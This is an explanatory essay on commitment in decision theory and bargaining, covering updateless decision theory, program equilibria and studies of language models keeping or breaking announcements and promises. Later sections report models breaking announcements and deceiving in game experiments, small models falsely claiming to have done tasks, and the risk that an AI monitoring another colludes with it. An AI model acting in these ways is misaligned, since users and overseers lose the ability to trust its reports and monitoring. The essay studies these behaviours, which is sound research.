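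Cohesive decision theory also handles cases in which information does harm. Meacham discusses ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the bettor will win it.

An EDT agent who hears that she will win bets on the Red Sox, because she prefers to win $2. If she hears that she will lose, she also bets on the Red Sox, because she prefers to lose only $1. Over the series she can expect to lose $7, while someone who ignores the announcements and bets on the Yankees can expect to gain $7. Before the first announcement, she would have bound herself to ignore them all.

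Critics ask why anyone should follow the probabilities she started with when she has better ones now. Meacham replies that the objection assumes the point in dispute, that the reasonable act is the one with the highest expected value by present probabilities. He thinks people should judge a decision theory by its verdicts on cases.

Some verdicts of cohesive decision theory are bad. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the company at a bar but expects to drink if she goes. The best complete strategy is to go and not drink, so by this theory she should go. Strotz's consistent planner would stay at home. The theory is therefore dangerous for people who can't rely on themselves to carry out the rest of the strategy, and they are the people who most need a commitment device. Meacham concludes only that disasters like Eve's count against standard decision theory, which may still be the most plausible theory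 overall.

### Bomb

The best-known objection to the updateless rule is a case MacAskill calls Bomb. A person must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn them slowly to death if they take it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because it predicted the person would take Right. It would have put no bomb there if it had predicted Left. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The person is alone in the universe, and no one will ever predict their choices again.

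FDT recommends taking Left. Judged in advance, a policy of taking Left even on seeing a bomb there saves $100 almost every time and carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of an agonising death. That policy is better for anyone who counts the death as a loss of less than $100 trillion trillion, and people take far larger risks for less when they cross a road to save a few minutes. But the person choosing can already see the bomb, so taking Left would kill them.

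MacAskill thinks any plausible theory has to satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if someone is certain what situation they are in and what each option will bring, they should choose the option that brings the most. CDT and EDT satisfy it here by recommending Right.

A commenter pointed out that the case is ambiguous, because the predictor worked by simulating the person and MacAskill does not specify what the simulated person saw. If the simulated person saw an empty Left box, a real bomb in Left means the predictor made a mistake about a different situation, and an updateless agent would take Right too. Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, removes the ambiguity by stipulating that the prediction was about what the person would do on seeing a bomb in Left, so the updateless agent has to take Left.

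Schwarz had made a similar objection before Bomb appeared. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he considers someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under FDT, this person should refuse, because people who refuse seldom face blackmail. Schwarz replies, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." For the same reason, he would take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

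Demski replies to MacAskill that a decision problem should include an account of how people come to face it. Almost nobody who would take Left ever sees a bomb there, so people with that policy nearly always do better. He argues that complaining about the rare exception is like complaining about a sensible bet after losing it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the person in front of the boxes can still take Right, while a gambler cannot withdraw a bet once the dice have fallen. Demski and MacAskill disagree about whether that person should act as if they had already placed the bet.

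The critics judge a choice by its branch, meaning what each option leads to from the situation the person is actually in. The defenders judge it by its policy, averaging the results over all the situations the person might have been in. Schwarz would test a theory by how well it does across many decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about", while Demski considers the way a problem came about to be part of the problem. Schwarz concedes that neither he nor his opponents can prove their judgement from neutral premises. The examples support this, since each side can point to money or lives that the other side's agents lose when the results are counted its own way, either from the actual situation or across all the possible ones.

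A commenter on MacAskill's essay observed that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening their eyes, so a person who takes Right has only failed to make a useful commitment in time. The reply was that this person had in fact made no commitment, which may be enough to make Right the rational choice. Arntzenius and colleagues take the same view of Eve.

MacAskill would assess acts and dispositions separately, as a defender of causal decision theory can in Newcomb's problem. Schmied objects that this approach fails in situations nobody could have considered when forming their dispositions, such as a counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin.

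### One large precommitment

Schmied suggests that supporters of the updateless rule should stop presenting it as a theory of rational choice and call it "commitment theory". Everyone agrees that binding oneself before meeting a predictor can help. So a person could make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. Schmied calls this the "great commitment".

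A hitchhiker who has reached town thinks that paying the driver is obviously irrational. She pays anyway because she is now the kind of person who does, which is why the driver picked her up. In Schmied's version of Bomb, a terrified person reaches for the safe box but cannot bring themselves to betray their past self, and takes Left. This advice is the same as FDT's, but a critic of FDT can accept it without agreeing that taking Left is rational. On this view, decision theory would study which choices are rational, while commitment theory would study how people should make their later selves act irrationally.

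The great commitment is an act of resolve, since it changes no options or payoffs. Schmied compares it to telling oneself to get up early, and accepts that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep it in front of a live bomb. The evidence on gym contracts and savings plans is discouraging, because many people broke those commitments even with money at stake.

The content of the commitment is also vague. Schmied argues that making it is good by definition, and leaves the details of what it covers to later research. One reader asked whether they had just committed to demanding $9 whenever they had to split $10 with someone. That question cannot be answered from the definition, because the best commitment depends on what the other person will do and on how much the reader is supposed to have known when making it.

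Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, raised a different objection in the comments. Dai thinks the meaning of "rational" matters more than making the advice palatable, because it is central to the question of what one should do. Dai argues that supporters should not concede that people ought to force their later selves to be irrational until they have ruled out a better account, on which people should always do what is rational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. Dai worried that this would win more people over at first but leave everyone more confused later. In a footnote, Schmied says that the framing ultimately fails because nobody can justify taking Left without the kind of metaphysical claims it tries to avoid.

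Dai's objection is strongest at the moment of choice. If the great commitment worked like Ulysses' ropes, the person in front of the boxes would have nothing to decide, and it would not matter whether the result was called rational. But a person held only by resolve can still ask what to do now, and on Schmied's account there are two answers. Commitment theory explains why someone might want to be a person who takes Left, but by design it does not settle whether that person has a good reason to take Left.

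### Held to the judgement of an earlier self

An updateless agent defers to her earlier self, who knew less. In counterfactual mugging this costs her only $100, because all she has learned since is how a coin landed. She can lose much more if her earlier self was wrong about the world or had never thought of something important.

It is also unclear which earlier self should count. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the probabilities a person happened to have first, and prefers those she ought to have if she had no evidence. But someone with no evidence would not know that she lives in a world with coins and predictors, or what kinds of people she is likely to meet.

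Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, try to soften the rule for agents who discover possibilities they had never considered. They are concerned about AI systems that commit themselves before they have thought of everything that matters. In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who moves first but chooses by predicting how she would respond. Alice loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves, and nothing if only the other driver swerves. If her policy is to drive straight even when the other driver does, a normal predictor foresees this and swerves, so Alice adopts that policy.

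She then sees the other driver coming straight at her, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers might go straight whatever she does. The paper calls such a driver "crazy".

- A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to her policy. She crashes and loses 10.
- An open-minded updateless agent asks what probability she should have given to crazy drivers at the start, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that is best by that probability. Driving straight has an expected cost of 10 times the probability, and swerving costs 1, so she swerves if the probability is above one in ten.

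Open-mindedness corrects Alice's starting probabilities for what she had failed to imagine, but not for what she has seen. Suppose she decides that she should have given a 5 percent chance to the other driver being crazy. Judged in advance, she then loses 0.5 on average by driving straight and 1 by swerving, so she drives straight. But a normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so the driver in front of her must be crazy, and she will certainly crash. This is the same problem as Bomb with smaller stakes, and anyone who thinks the person in Bomb should take Right will think Alice should swerve.

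Other people can also exploit an open mind. Suppose Alice would put the chance of crazy drivers above one in ten once she thought of them. A normal predictor can then drive straight at her on purpose, to make her think of crazy drivers and swerve. She loses 1, while a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing.

Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both follow the best policy according to her improved starting probabilities and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the best policy and accept that others will sometimes exploit it. They leave open how she should choose the new probabilities, although her policy depends heavily on them. For example, an agent who gave equal weight to every type of driver she could think of would assign crazy drivers a probability of one half and always swerve.

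The difficulty extends beyond surprises to facts that Dana could calculate herself. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi, and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. While Dana doesn't know the digit, paying is worth $4,950 to her. Once she has calculated that it is odd, paying is a pure loss by her new probabilities. So she has a reason to avoid the calculation, or to keep it from affecting her choice. But she may need the digit for something else, and an agent who refused to learn would do badly at almost everything.

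If she learns everything before deciding which facts to act on, and what she has learned affects that decision, she will use the fact that the digit is odd and keep her $100. If what she has learned doesn't affect the decision, she has settled in advance which facts to ignore, and is being updateless about them. Either way, she has to decide which information may change how she weighs policies, using whatever beliefs she has at the time.

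Which policy is best depends on the agent's starting beliefs. Suppose some visitors play the counterfactual mugging game, while others give $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay in it and nothing to anyone else. Committing to pay is better if fewer than about 33 percent of visitors reward refusal. An agent who puts the share at 20 percent should commit to paying, because it expects $3,960 a visit from paying and $2,000 from refusing. At 50 percent, the expected amounts are $2,475 for paying and $5,000 for refusing, so an agent with that estimate should commit to refusing. Both agents are acting as they would have bound themselves to act, even though at least one of them has the share wrong.

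## Can a computer program or an AI system bind itself?

An updateless agent has nothing but her own decision rule to hold her to a policy. People are bad at this, but a computer program follows whatever instructions it contains, so precommitment can look trivial for a machine. Take any program that makes decisions and wrap it in another that first checks a list of past commitments:

```
function choose(situation):
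    if situation is in commitments:
        return commitments[situation]
    otherwise:
        return decide(situation)
```

The wrapper needs only an if-statement and some memory. Suppose Dana is a program that follows CDT. The day before the predictor studies her, she adds an entry specifying one box for Newcomb's problem. When she reaches the boxes, the wrapper finds the entry and returns "one box" without running `decide`.

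This works only if the entry is still there when Dana chooses between the boxes. Dana makes other decisions after the prediction and before that choice, and could decide to delete the entry. CDT recommends deleting it once the prediction is fixed. Even if `decide` has no access to the list, the computer's owner may have access. A predictor who expects Dana or the owner to delete the entry will leave the closed box empty.

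A machine's precommitment therefore has to meet three conditions:

- Nobody, including the machine and its owner, can change the rule before it applies.
- The machine carries out the rule as written.
- The other party can check both of these things in advance.

A private commitment, such as the gym-goer's fine, can do without the last condition.

### Rewriting, delegating and using an outside mechanism

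Suppose Schelling's house buyer, who wants to convince the seller that he will not pay more than $16,000, negotiates through software.

A buyer could have his bargaining program rewrite itself, deleting every instruction that could produce an offer above $16,000. The new program cannot undo this, but the buyer can restore the old one from a backup. The seller also needs assurance that the code she has read is the code that is running. Even an irreversible rewrite binds the program only from that moment on. This is why "Son of CDT", the program that a causal decision theory (CDT) agent would rewrite itself into, still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor scanned the agent before the rewrite.

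The buyer could instead hand the decision to a delegate, such as a broker or an AI agent, publish its instructions, and let the seller inspect a log of what it does. A delegate can deal with situations that nobody foresaw, but it may also misread its instructions, or a clever seller may talk it out of following them. The log shows these failures only after they happen. The buyer can also dismiss the delegate and make an offer himself, unless he has given up the power to do so.

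An outside mechanism takes the decision away from both of them. With escrow, a neutral party holds $5,000 of the buyer's money and gives it to someone else if he pays more than $16,000. As with the buyer's bet, the seller may pay the person who would receive the money to cancel the arrangement. A smart contract, a program that runs on a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, can destroy the $5,000 automatically instead, so the seller has nobody to pay off. But the contract relies on an outside report of the sale price, and the buyer and seller can report $16,000 and settle another $2,000 in cash.

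Smart contracts can also have bugs, like any other software. In 2016 investors put money into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum network. Attackers found a flaw in the code and withdrew about $50 million. The code had run exactly as written, but it allowed something the investors had not intended. Ethereum's users then adopted a changed version of the ledger that gave the investors their money back. Enough people acting together could therefore override a rule that was supposed to be beyond anyone's control.

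### Programs that read each other

Game theorists have studied what machines could achieve if all three conditions held. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, build on a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz, who let players submit programs in place of moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a program game works as follows:

1. Ann and Ben each write a program and hand it to a referee.
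2. The referee gives each program the full text of the other.
3. Each program outputs "cooperate" or "defect".
4. The payoffs are as before: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector, whose partner gets 0.

In the ordinary game, a player always does better by defecting. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben each submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If Ann submits anything else, Ben's program defects and she gets at most 1. The same is true for Ben, so neither can gain by switching programs. Game theorists call such a pair a program equilibrium.

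The rules of the game commit the players because nobody can swap programs after the exchange, and the referee runs exactly what the players submitted. Outside the game, something else has to ensure that the program each player submitted is the one that runs.

Exact matching is also fragile. If Ben adds a space or renames a variable, the texts differ and both programs defect. Two people who wrote the same idea in different words would get 1 each, so they have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

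### Proofs instead of matching text

Critch and colleagues study programs that look for a proof of what the other program will do, so the wording of the other program's code doesn't matter. Each program can search for proofs of up to *k* characters.

- **DUPOC** ("defect unless proof of cooperation") cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it.
- **CUPOD** ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects only if it finds a proof that the other program will defect against it.

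If the proof system never proves anything false, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, so nobody can exploit it. CUPOD never exploits anyone, but it can be exploited if its search is too short. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short. If the limit is a billion characters, it finds a proof that the program defects, and so it defects too.

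Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains this. According to the theorem, if a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both copies cooperate". If it has a proof short enough for the copies to find, both will cooperate, which makes the statement true.

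1. If the statement has a proof of at most *k* characters, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true.
2. Anyone can establish step 1 by reading the code, without knowing whether such a proof exists.
3. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length guarantees that the proof fits within *k* characters when *k* is large.
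4. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

The same reasoning applies to two copies of CUPOD, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". If there is a short enough proof that both copies defect, both will find it and defect. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists. So CUPOD, which cooperates by default, defects against its own copy, even though the suspicious program cooperates with its copy. Critch and colleagues conclude that people cannot yet trust their intuitions about such programs, even when they can read every line.

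Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since solved the open problem of what happens when CUPOD meets DUPOC, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. A symmetry between the programs suggests the outcome. CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects, and DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates. Swapping cooperation and defection turns each program into the other, so if one has a short enough proof, the other should too. But if DUPOC found its proof, it would cooperate, and CUPOD's proof would be false. Neither program can therefore find a proof, so both fall back on their defaults. DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

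Duclaux and colleagues wrote their framework in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also studied programs that have only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information allowed more cooperation, both in equilibrium and in simulated populations where successful programs multiply. They regard this partly as a warning, because if a company uses one AI system to monitor another, cooperation between the two is collusion.

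Proof-based programs would be hard to use in practice. The ones Critch and colleagues describe search for a proof by trying every string of up to *k* characters in alphabetical order, which would take any real computer far too long. Real verifiers search more efficiently, but as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, no method can work out the behaviour of every possible program. DUPOC defects against any program it cannot prove will cooperate, even one that would, so players who expect to meet it have a reason to write code that is easy to verify.

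Program games also don't determine how players share the gains from cooperation. Programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone, including very unequal ones.

### Language models as authors of programs

A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. Lin and colleagues argue that giving one agent another's weights to read is impractical, because the numbers have no clear meaning on their own. DUPOC, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other agent will, would find no proof in the weights and would defect. A model can get around this by writing a short program that other agents can read and letting that program make its choice.

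In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether models can read such programs. They took 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and strategy names. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was still right 84 percent of the time.

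These are 2025 models, and current ones are much better with code. Even so, o4-mini compares well with the laboratory subjects who predicted each other's choices after talking. Their ratio of *p* to *q* in Gauthier's condition was about 1.3. If o4-mini's errors were equally common in both directions, two cooperators would recognise each other about 77 percent of the time and mistake a defector for a cooperator 12 percent of the time, a ratio of about 6.5. With the payoffs in Gauthier's example, cooperating only with other cooperators would then be the better strategy once about 18 percent of the population did it. The comparison favours the model, because nobody wrote the test programs to fool a reader.

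Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten rounds. In each round the agents submitted programs that played a ten-move game, and then they could read each other's code and write new programs. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

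The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of either honest or deceptive agents could withstand competition from the other types. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents with no instructions about honesty drove out both. The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first round and later relied more on how the opponent had played. A program bound its author for only one round, since the author was free to replace it in the next.

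### What models announce and what they do

Models more often make commitments in words. These commitments remove none of the model's options, so they are more like resolve than like Ann's locked steering wheel. The developer can retrain the model afterwards, and a different prompt can produce a different answer.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models what they and the other players had "publicly announced" in a game, and asked what they would actually do. Each of the six games was played once, with no penalty for breaking an announcement. The models broke their own announcement in 56.6 percent of scenarios on average, from 29 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

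This figure overstates how readily models break promises. The researchers told the models to maximise their own outcome. They also wrote the announcements themselves and covered every possible combination, so they often assigned a model a foolish plan. In one game, for example, each player chooses an effort level from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest level in the group minus twice their own. If a model has "announced" 5 and everyone else has announced 2, it gets 6 − 10 = −4 by keeping its word and 6 − 4 = 2 by dropping to 2, which leaves nobody else worse off. Models broke their announcements 73 percent of the time when doing so helped them without harming the group, and 38 percent of the time when it helped them but harmed the group.

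A rule does little to bind a model if the model applies it differently on each run, and the same experiment shows how much a model's answers can vary. The researchers asked each model every question five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 93 percent of scenarios, while Qwen3-30B did so in only 22 percent.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, let models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, received the others' announcements and then acted. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five used the same model.

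| Model | Game with the fewest breaches | Game with the most breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0% (matching the group's lowest effort) | 61.9% (volunteering to bear a cost for the group) |
| **GPT-5.2** | 15.3% (matching the group's lowest effort) | 96.7% (splitting a restaurant bill) |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 10.2% (fishing in a shared lake) | 98.6% (going to a bar that may be crowded) |

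No model was consistently reliable or unreliable. In the conditions with the most breaches, more than 90 percent of the breaches were already in the agents' private plans, so most of these agents had not changed their minds after hearing the others. The plans are text the models generated and may not reflect how they reached their choices.

The restaurant game shows that an agent can keep its word without being bound by it. Five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person who eats it and costs $8, and a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Each diner gains $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 if everyone orders the expensive one, but any single diner does better by ordering the expensive dish because the others pay most of the extra cost.

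When Claude and GPT agents played this game together, they began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about 90 percent of the time. By the fourth round they were still ordering the expensive dish, but they now announced it truthfully. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, even though they had changed only their announcements.

Llama agents behaved as if other agents' announcements were binding, and this cost them money. One Llama agent among four GPT agents earned $0.82 a round on average, while the GPT agents earned $2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02, while they earned $2.62. The Llama agent did even worse when it heard all the other announcements before making its own.

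### Promises that outlast the conversation

A model can also fail to keep a promise because it is not running at the promised time. A chatbot that offers to remind someone tomorrow may not run again until that person writes to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise empty if nothing in the system could carry it out. The model may lack a tool for the task or be inactive at the promised time, or the promise may depend on someone the model cannot oblige to act, as in "a colleague will call you back".

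Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests that invite such promises, including reminders, callbacks and things to remember for next time. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open models failed in 45.9 percent of responses, either by making empty promises or by claiming to have done things they had not done. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model that also served as the study's judge, failed in 4.4 percent.

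When the small models had no scheduling tool, telling them that they ran only when the user wrote to them, and would remember nothing afterwards, cut their failures nearly in half. Telling them this made no difference when they had the tool. With the tool, the usual failure was to promise a reminder without setting one, and every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, did this at least sometimes. A model that does set the reminder has used an outside mechanism, because the scheduler will act whatever happens to the conversation.

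It can also be unclear who made the promise. *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, notes that AI systems can copy, split and merge, and that what seems to be one agent may consist of many instances of several models. If one copy of a model agrees to a deal and the developer then deletes that conversation, it is uncertain whether the other copies, or a later version with different weights, owe anything.

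### Promises made to an AI

People may also want to make promises that an AI system can rely on. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) considers deals with AI systems that do not share human goals but are too weak to take control. The AI would work safely and usefully for a fixed period, and people would compensate it later. But the AI could not sue if people broke their promise, just as someone dealing with a corporation that had no "right to be sued" could not take it to court.

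Nardo's solution is to put people in the middle:

1. The AI names people it trusts to keep their word, preferably in several countries.
2. The company signs an ordinary contract with each of them. They publicly recommend that AIs work for the company, and the company pays them if the AI keeps its side and would spend the money acceptably.
3. Each person promises the AI to spend the money as it asks.

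Courts can enforce the contract, because both parties are legal persons, but not the promise to the AI, which depends on the person's honesty. One commenter on the proposal suggested keeping the money in escrow or in a smart contract, so that the trusted people would only judge whether the AI had earned it and would not be tempted to keep it. Another described a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. Nardo replied that the credibility would come mostly from particular people's record of keeping promises, and less from legal or cryptographic mechanisms.

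An article in Lawfare proposes giving AI systems contract rights directly, as the law already does for corporations. Nardo doubts that legislatures and courts will do this soon enough. Other commenters opposed making such deals at all. One warned that an AI can more easily manipulate researchers who feel they owe it something, and that AIs that are good at manipulation would get the best deals.

A company will also have trouble getting an AI to believe its promises, because companies routinely lie to their models. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) explains that developers test models by putting them in invented situations, so a model that receives an offer can reasonably suspect a test. Customers can pretend to be the developer, no law forbids defrauding an AI, and the developer has selected almost everything the model knows.

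Under the draft policy, a company would reserve a pair of text markers for statements it guarantees to be honest. It would remove the markers from anything customers type, let only a few authorised employees use them, and train its models to recognise them. A compliance officer would review every use and publish a report each quarter. The policy allows false statements between the markers in two cases. They may appear in the text used for a model's initial training, since people will discuss the policy online. The company may also test some models with them, but only after training those models not to rely on the markers.

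The company would also keep the weights of every model it had deployed, so that it could compensate them later. The draft states an intention to provide this compensation but makes no firm commitment. It also leaves blank how the company could amend the policy, although Forethought recommends that any real version specify this. Without such a rule, a model has little assurance that future management will keep the promise.

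Neither proposal gives the AI an independent way to check what people tell it. Mikhail Samin objected that, under Nardo's scheme, an AI cannot easily tell whether the company has really signed the contracts or is faking the evidence. A model can look for a public record of the honesty policy, but the company controls any search tool it uses. Nardo accepts that faked evidence is a serious problem but suggests that it is a smaller one for AI systems with extensive access to the outside world, because a live video call with a trusted person is harder to fake than an email. Another commenter, Davidmanheim, pointed out that the same access makes the AI harder for people to monitor.

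## How does a binding demand win a larger share in bargaining?

Nardo and Forethought want credible promises so that people and AI systems can make deals that benefit both. A party that can bind itself credibly can also use that ability to take a larger share of the benefit.

Schelling distinguishes finding deals that help both sides from dividing the gains, which he calls "pure bargaining". Suppose the buyer in his house example would pay up to $20,000 and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. Both prefer any price in between to no sale. At $18,000 the buyer would pay more if he had to, the seller would take less, and each knows this about the other. The same is true of every other price inside the range, so the situation doesn't determine where they stop.

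### Why weakness can help

The buyer is in a weak position because he can raise his offer. If the seller sees that the buyer can no longer pay more than $16,000, the seller has to choose between a small gain and none. This is what Schelling means by "weakness is often strength". He gives the example of a man who knocks on a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and says the man is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

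Negotiators can create this kind of weakness deliberately. In Schelling's example, union leaders want $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. They tell their members that the firm can easily pay $2 and that any negotiator who settles for much less is incompetent. The leaders then cannot accept $1.60 without risking their jobs, and management can see this. A government can get the same result if a law binds its negotiators and the legislature will not meet again in time to change it.

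Union leaders stake their reputation on a demand only if the members learn both what they demanded and what they got, so management may ask for secret talks. A union that deals with many employers can also argue that conceding to one would weaken its position with the others, an argument not available to a firm with one plant and one union.

The other side can also attack a commitment by argument. If union leaders have promised a raise in line with "productivity", management can point out that its offer satisfies one of the word's several meanings. The leaders can then retreat without appearing to. Schelling notes that an easy way out weakens a commitment from the start, which hurts whoever made it.

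### The Nash demand game

In 1953, the mathematician John Nash used a simple game to study bargaining. Ann and Ben want to divide a pie worth 1. Each writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to no more than 1, each gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Suppose Ann demands 0.7 and Ben demands 0.3. If Ann demanded more, the demands would exceed the pie and she would get nothing. If she demanded less, she would get less. The same is true for Ben, so neither can gain by changing their demand alone, and the two demands form an equilibrium. So do 0.5 and 0.5, 0.99 and 0.01, and every other pair that adds up to 1. There is also an equilibrium in which both demand the whole pie and get nothing, because neither can get anything by changing their demand alone.

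An early commitment therefore settles the split that the rules of the game leave open. If Ann binds herself to demanding 0.7 and Ben knows it, he can take 0.3 or get nothing. In theory she could demand 0.99, but responders in the ultimatum game face the same choice, and they often reject very low offers.

Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first person to make an offer with these words wins, and bargaining is over. He then supposes that people must bargain by letter and that the words bind the writer on signing. Ann may sign a demand for most of the pie while a similar letter from Ben is already in the post. Both are then bound to incompatible demands and cannot make a deal.

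A person who cannot receive letters has an advantage if the other person knows it. If Ben's letter can't reach Ann, it can't deter her from signing, so only Ben can prevent the stalemate.

### When both sides try at once

An example shows why Ann and Ben might both take this risk. Each can either wait or try to bind themselves to a demand for 0.9 of the pie. They decide at the same time, and each attempt has an independent 50 percent chance of holding. If only one attempt holds, the other person accepts the remaining 0.1. If both hold, there is no deal. If neither holds, they split the pie equally.

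- If both wait, each gets 0.5.
- If only Ann tries, she gets 0.9 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, an average of 0.7. Ben gets 0.3.
- If both try, there are four equally likely results for Ann: 0.9 if only her attempt holds, 0.1 if only Ben's does, 0.5 if neither does, and nothing if both do. Her average is 0.375, and so is Ben's.

The table lists Ann's payoff first.

| | Ben waits | Ben tries |
|---|---|---|
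| **Ann waits** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| **Ann tries** | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.375, 0.375 |

If Ben waits, Ann does better by trying (0.7 against 0.5). If Ben tries, she still does better by trying (0.375 against 0.3). Trying is therefore her dominant choice, the better one whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. So they both try, and each expects 0.375 instead of the 0.5 they would get by both waiting, with a 25 percent chance that they lose everything.

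This is a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike a driver in Chicken, Ann wants to try even if she is sure that Ben will.

The result depends on the size of the demand, *d*, and the chance that an attempt holds, *q*. If Ben waits, Ann gains by trying for any demand above one half. If Ben tries, her two choices are worth:

```
Try:    q(1 - q)·d + (1 - q)q·(1 - d) + (1 - q)²/2  =  (1 - q²)/2
Wait:   q(1 - d) + (1 - q)/2

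Trying is better if  q < 2d - 1
```

With a demand of 0.9, each side does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, if the chance that a commitment holds is below 0.8. Above 0.8, the game becomes Chicken, and each side prefers to wait if the other tries. With a demand of 0.6, the cutoff is 0.2. If Ann and Ben can each try for 0.6 with a 50 percent chance of success, and Ben tries, Ann gets an average of 0.45 by waiting and 0.375 by trying too, so she waits. Greedy demands make conflict more likely partly because the other side would get little by giving in, and so has little to lose by trying too.

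### Uncertain costs of backing down

In this example, a commitment holds or fails purely by chance. In a model that the economist Vincent Crawford published in 1982, people choose whether to stand by their demands. They make these demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. If the demands are incompatible, each person learns their own loss but not the other's, and then either stands firm or accepts what the other's demand leaves.

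In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2011) analyzes a simplified version in which the cost of backing down is either zero or more than the whole pie. A bargainer with the high cost always sticks to their demand. If both back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of what is left.

Suppose each person has a 20 percent chance of the high cost, and Ben demands half. Ann can demand half as well and be sure of getting it. If she demands 0.6, anyone whose cost turns out to be zero does best to give way, and there are four possibilities:

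- Both have the high cost (4 percent). There is no deal, and she gets nothing.
- Only Ann has it (16 percent). Ben gives way, and she gets 0.6.
- Only Ben has it (16 percent). She gives way and gets 0.5.
- Neither has it (64 percent). Both give way, and she gets 0.55.

Her average is 0.528, so she is better off asking for more than half, and an equal split is not an equilibrium. Dutta shows that if the chance *q* of the high cost is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. For any *q*, there is also an equilibrium in which negotiations fail with probability *q*². Two people can therefore fail to reach a deal even when both want one and know exactly how large the pie is.

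This result depends on the assumption that backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole amount at stake. Dutta also considers costs that can take any value in a range and that both sides can observe almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. Disagreement then disappears if both sides face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and at least as likely to be high as they would be if every value in the range were equally likely. A greedy demand backfires in these cases because it leaves the other side less to accept, which makes them more likely to stick to their own demand.

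Dutta thinks public disputes often fit this version. When the Indian activist Anna Hazare demanded changes to an anti-corruption bill, rallies and opinion polls soon showed everyone how much support he would lose by retreating. The government, which had less to lose, backed down.

### Known costs and larger shares

Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, assumes that both sides know from the start what backing down would cost each of them, and that this cost rises the further one retreats. The model has a single equilibrium, in which a person's share rises with their own marginal cost of conceding a little more. A union leader who loses more support for each cent conceded should therefore concede less.

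An example in Dutta (2012), *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, shows what limits this advantage. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing a pie of size 1, and each loses one unit of reputation for every unit of pie they concede, on top of the unit itself. Ann demands 0.8 and expects Ben to ask for the remaining 0.2. He demands 0.45 instead, so their demands exceed the pie by 0.25.

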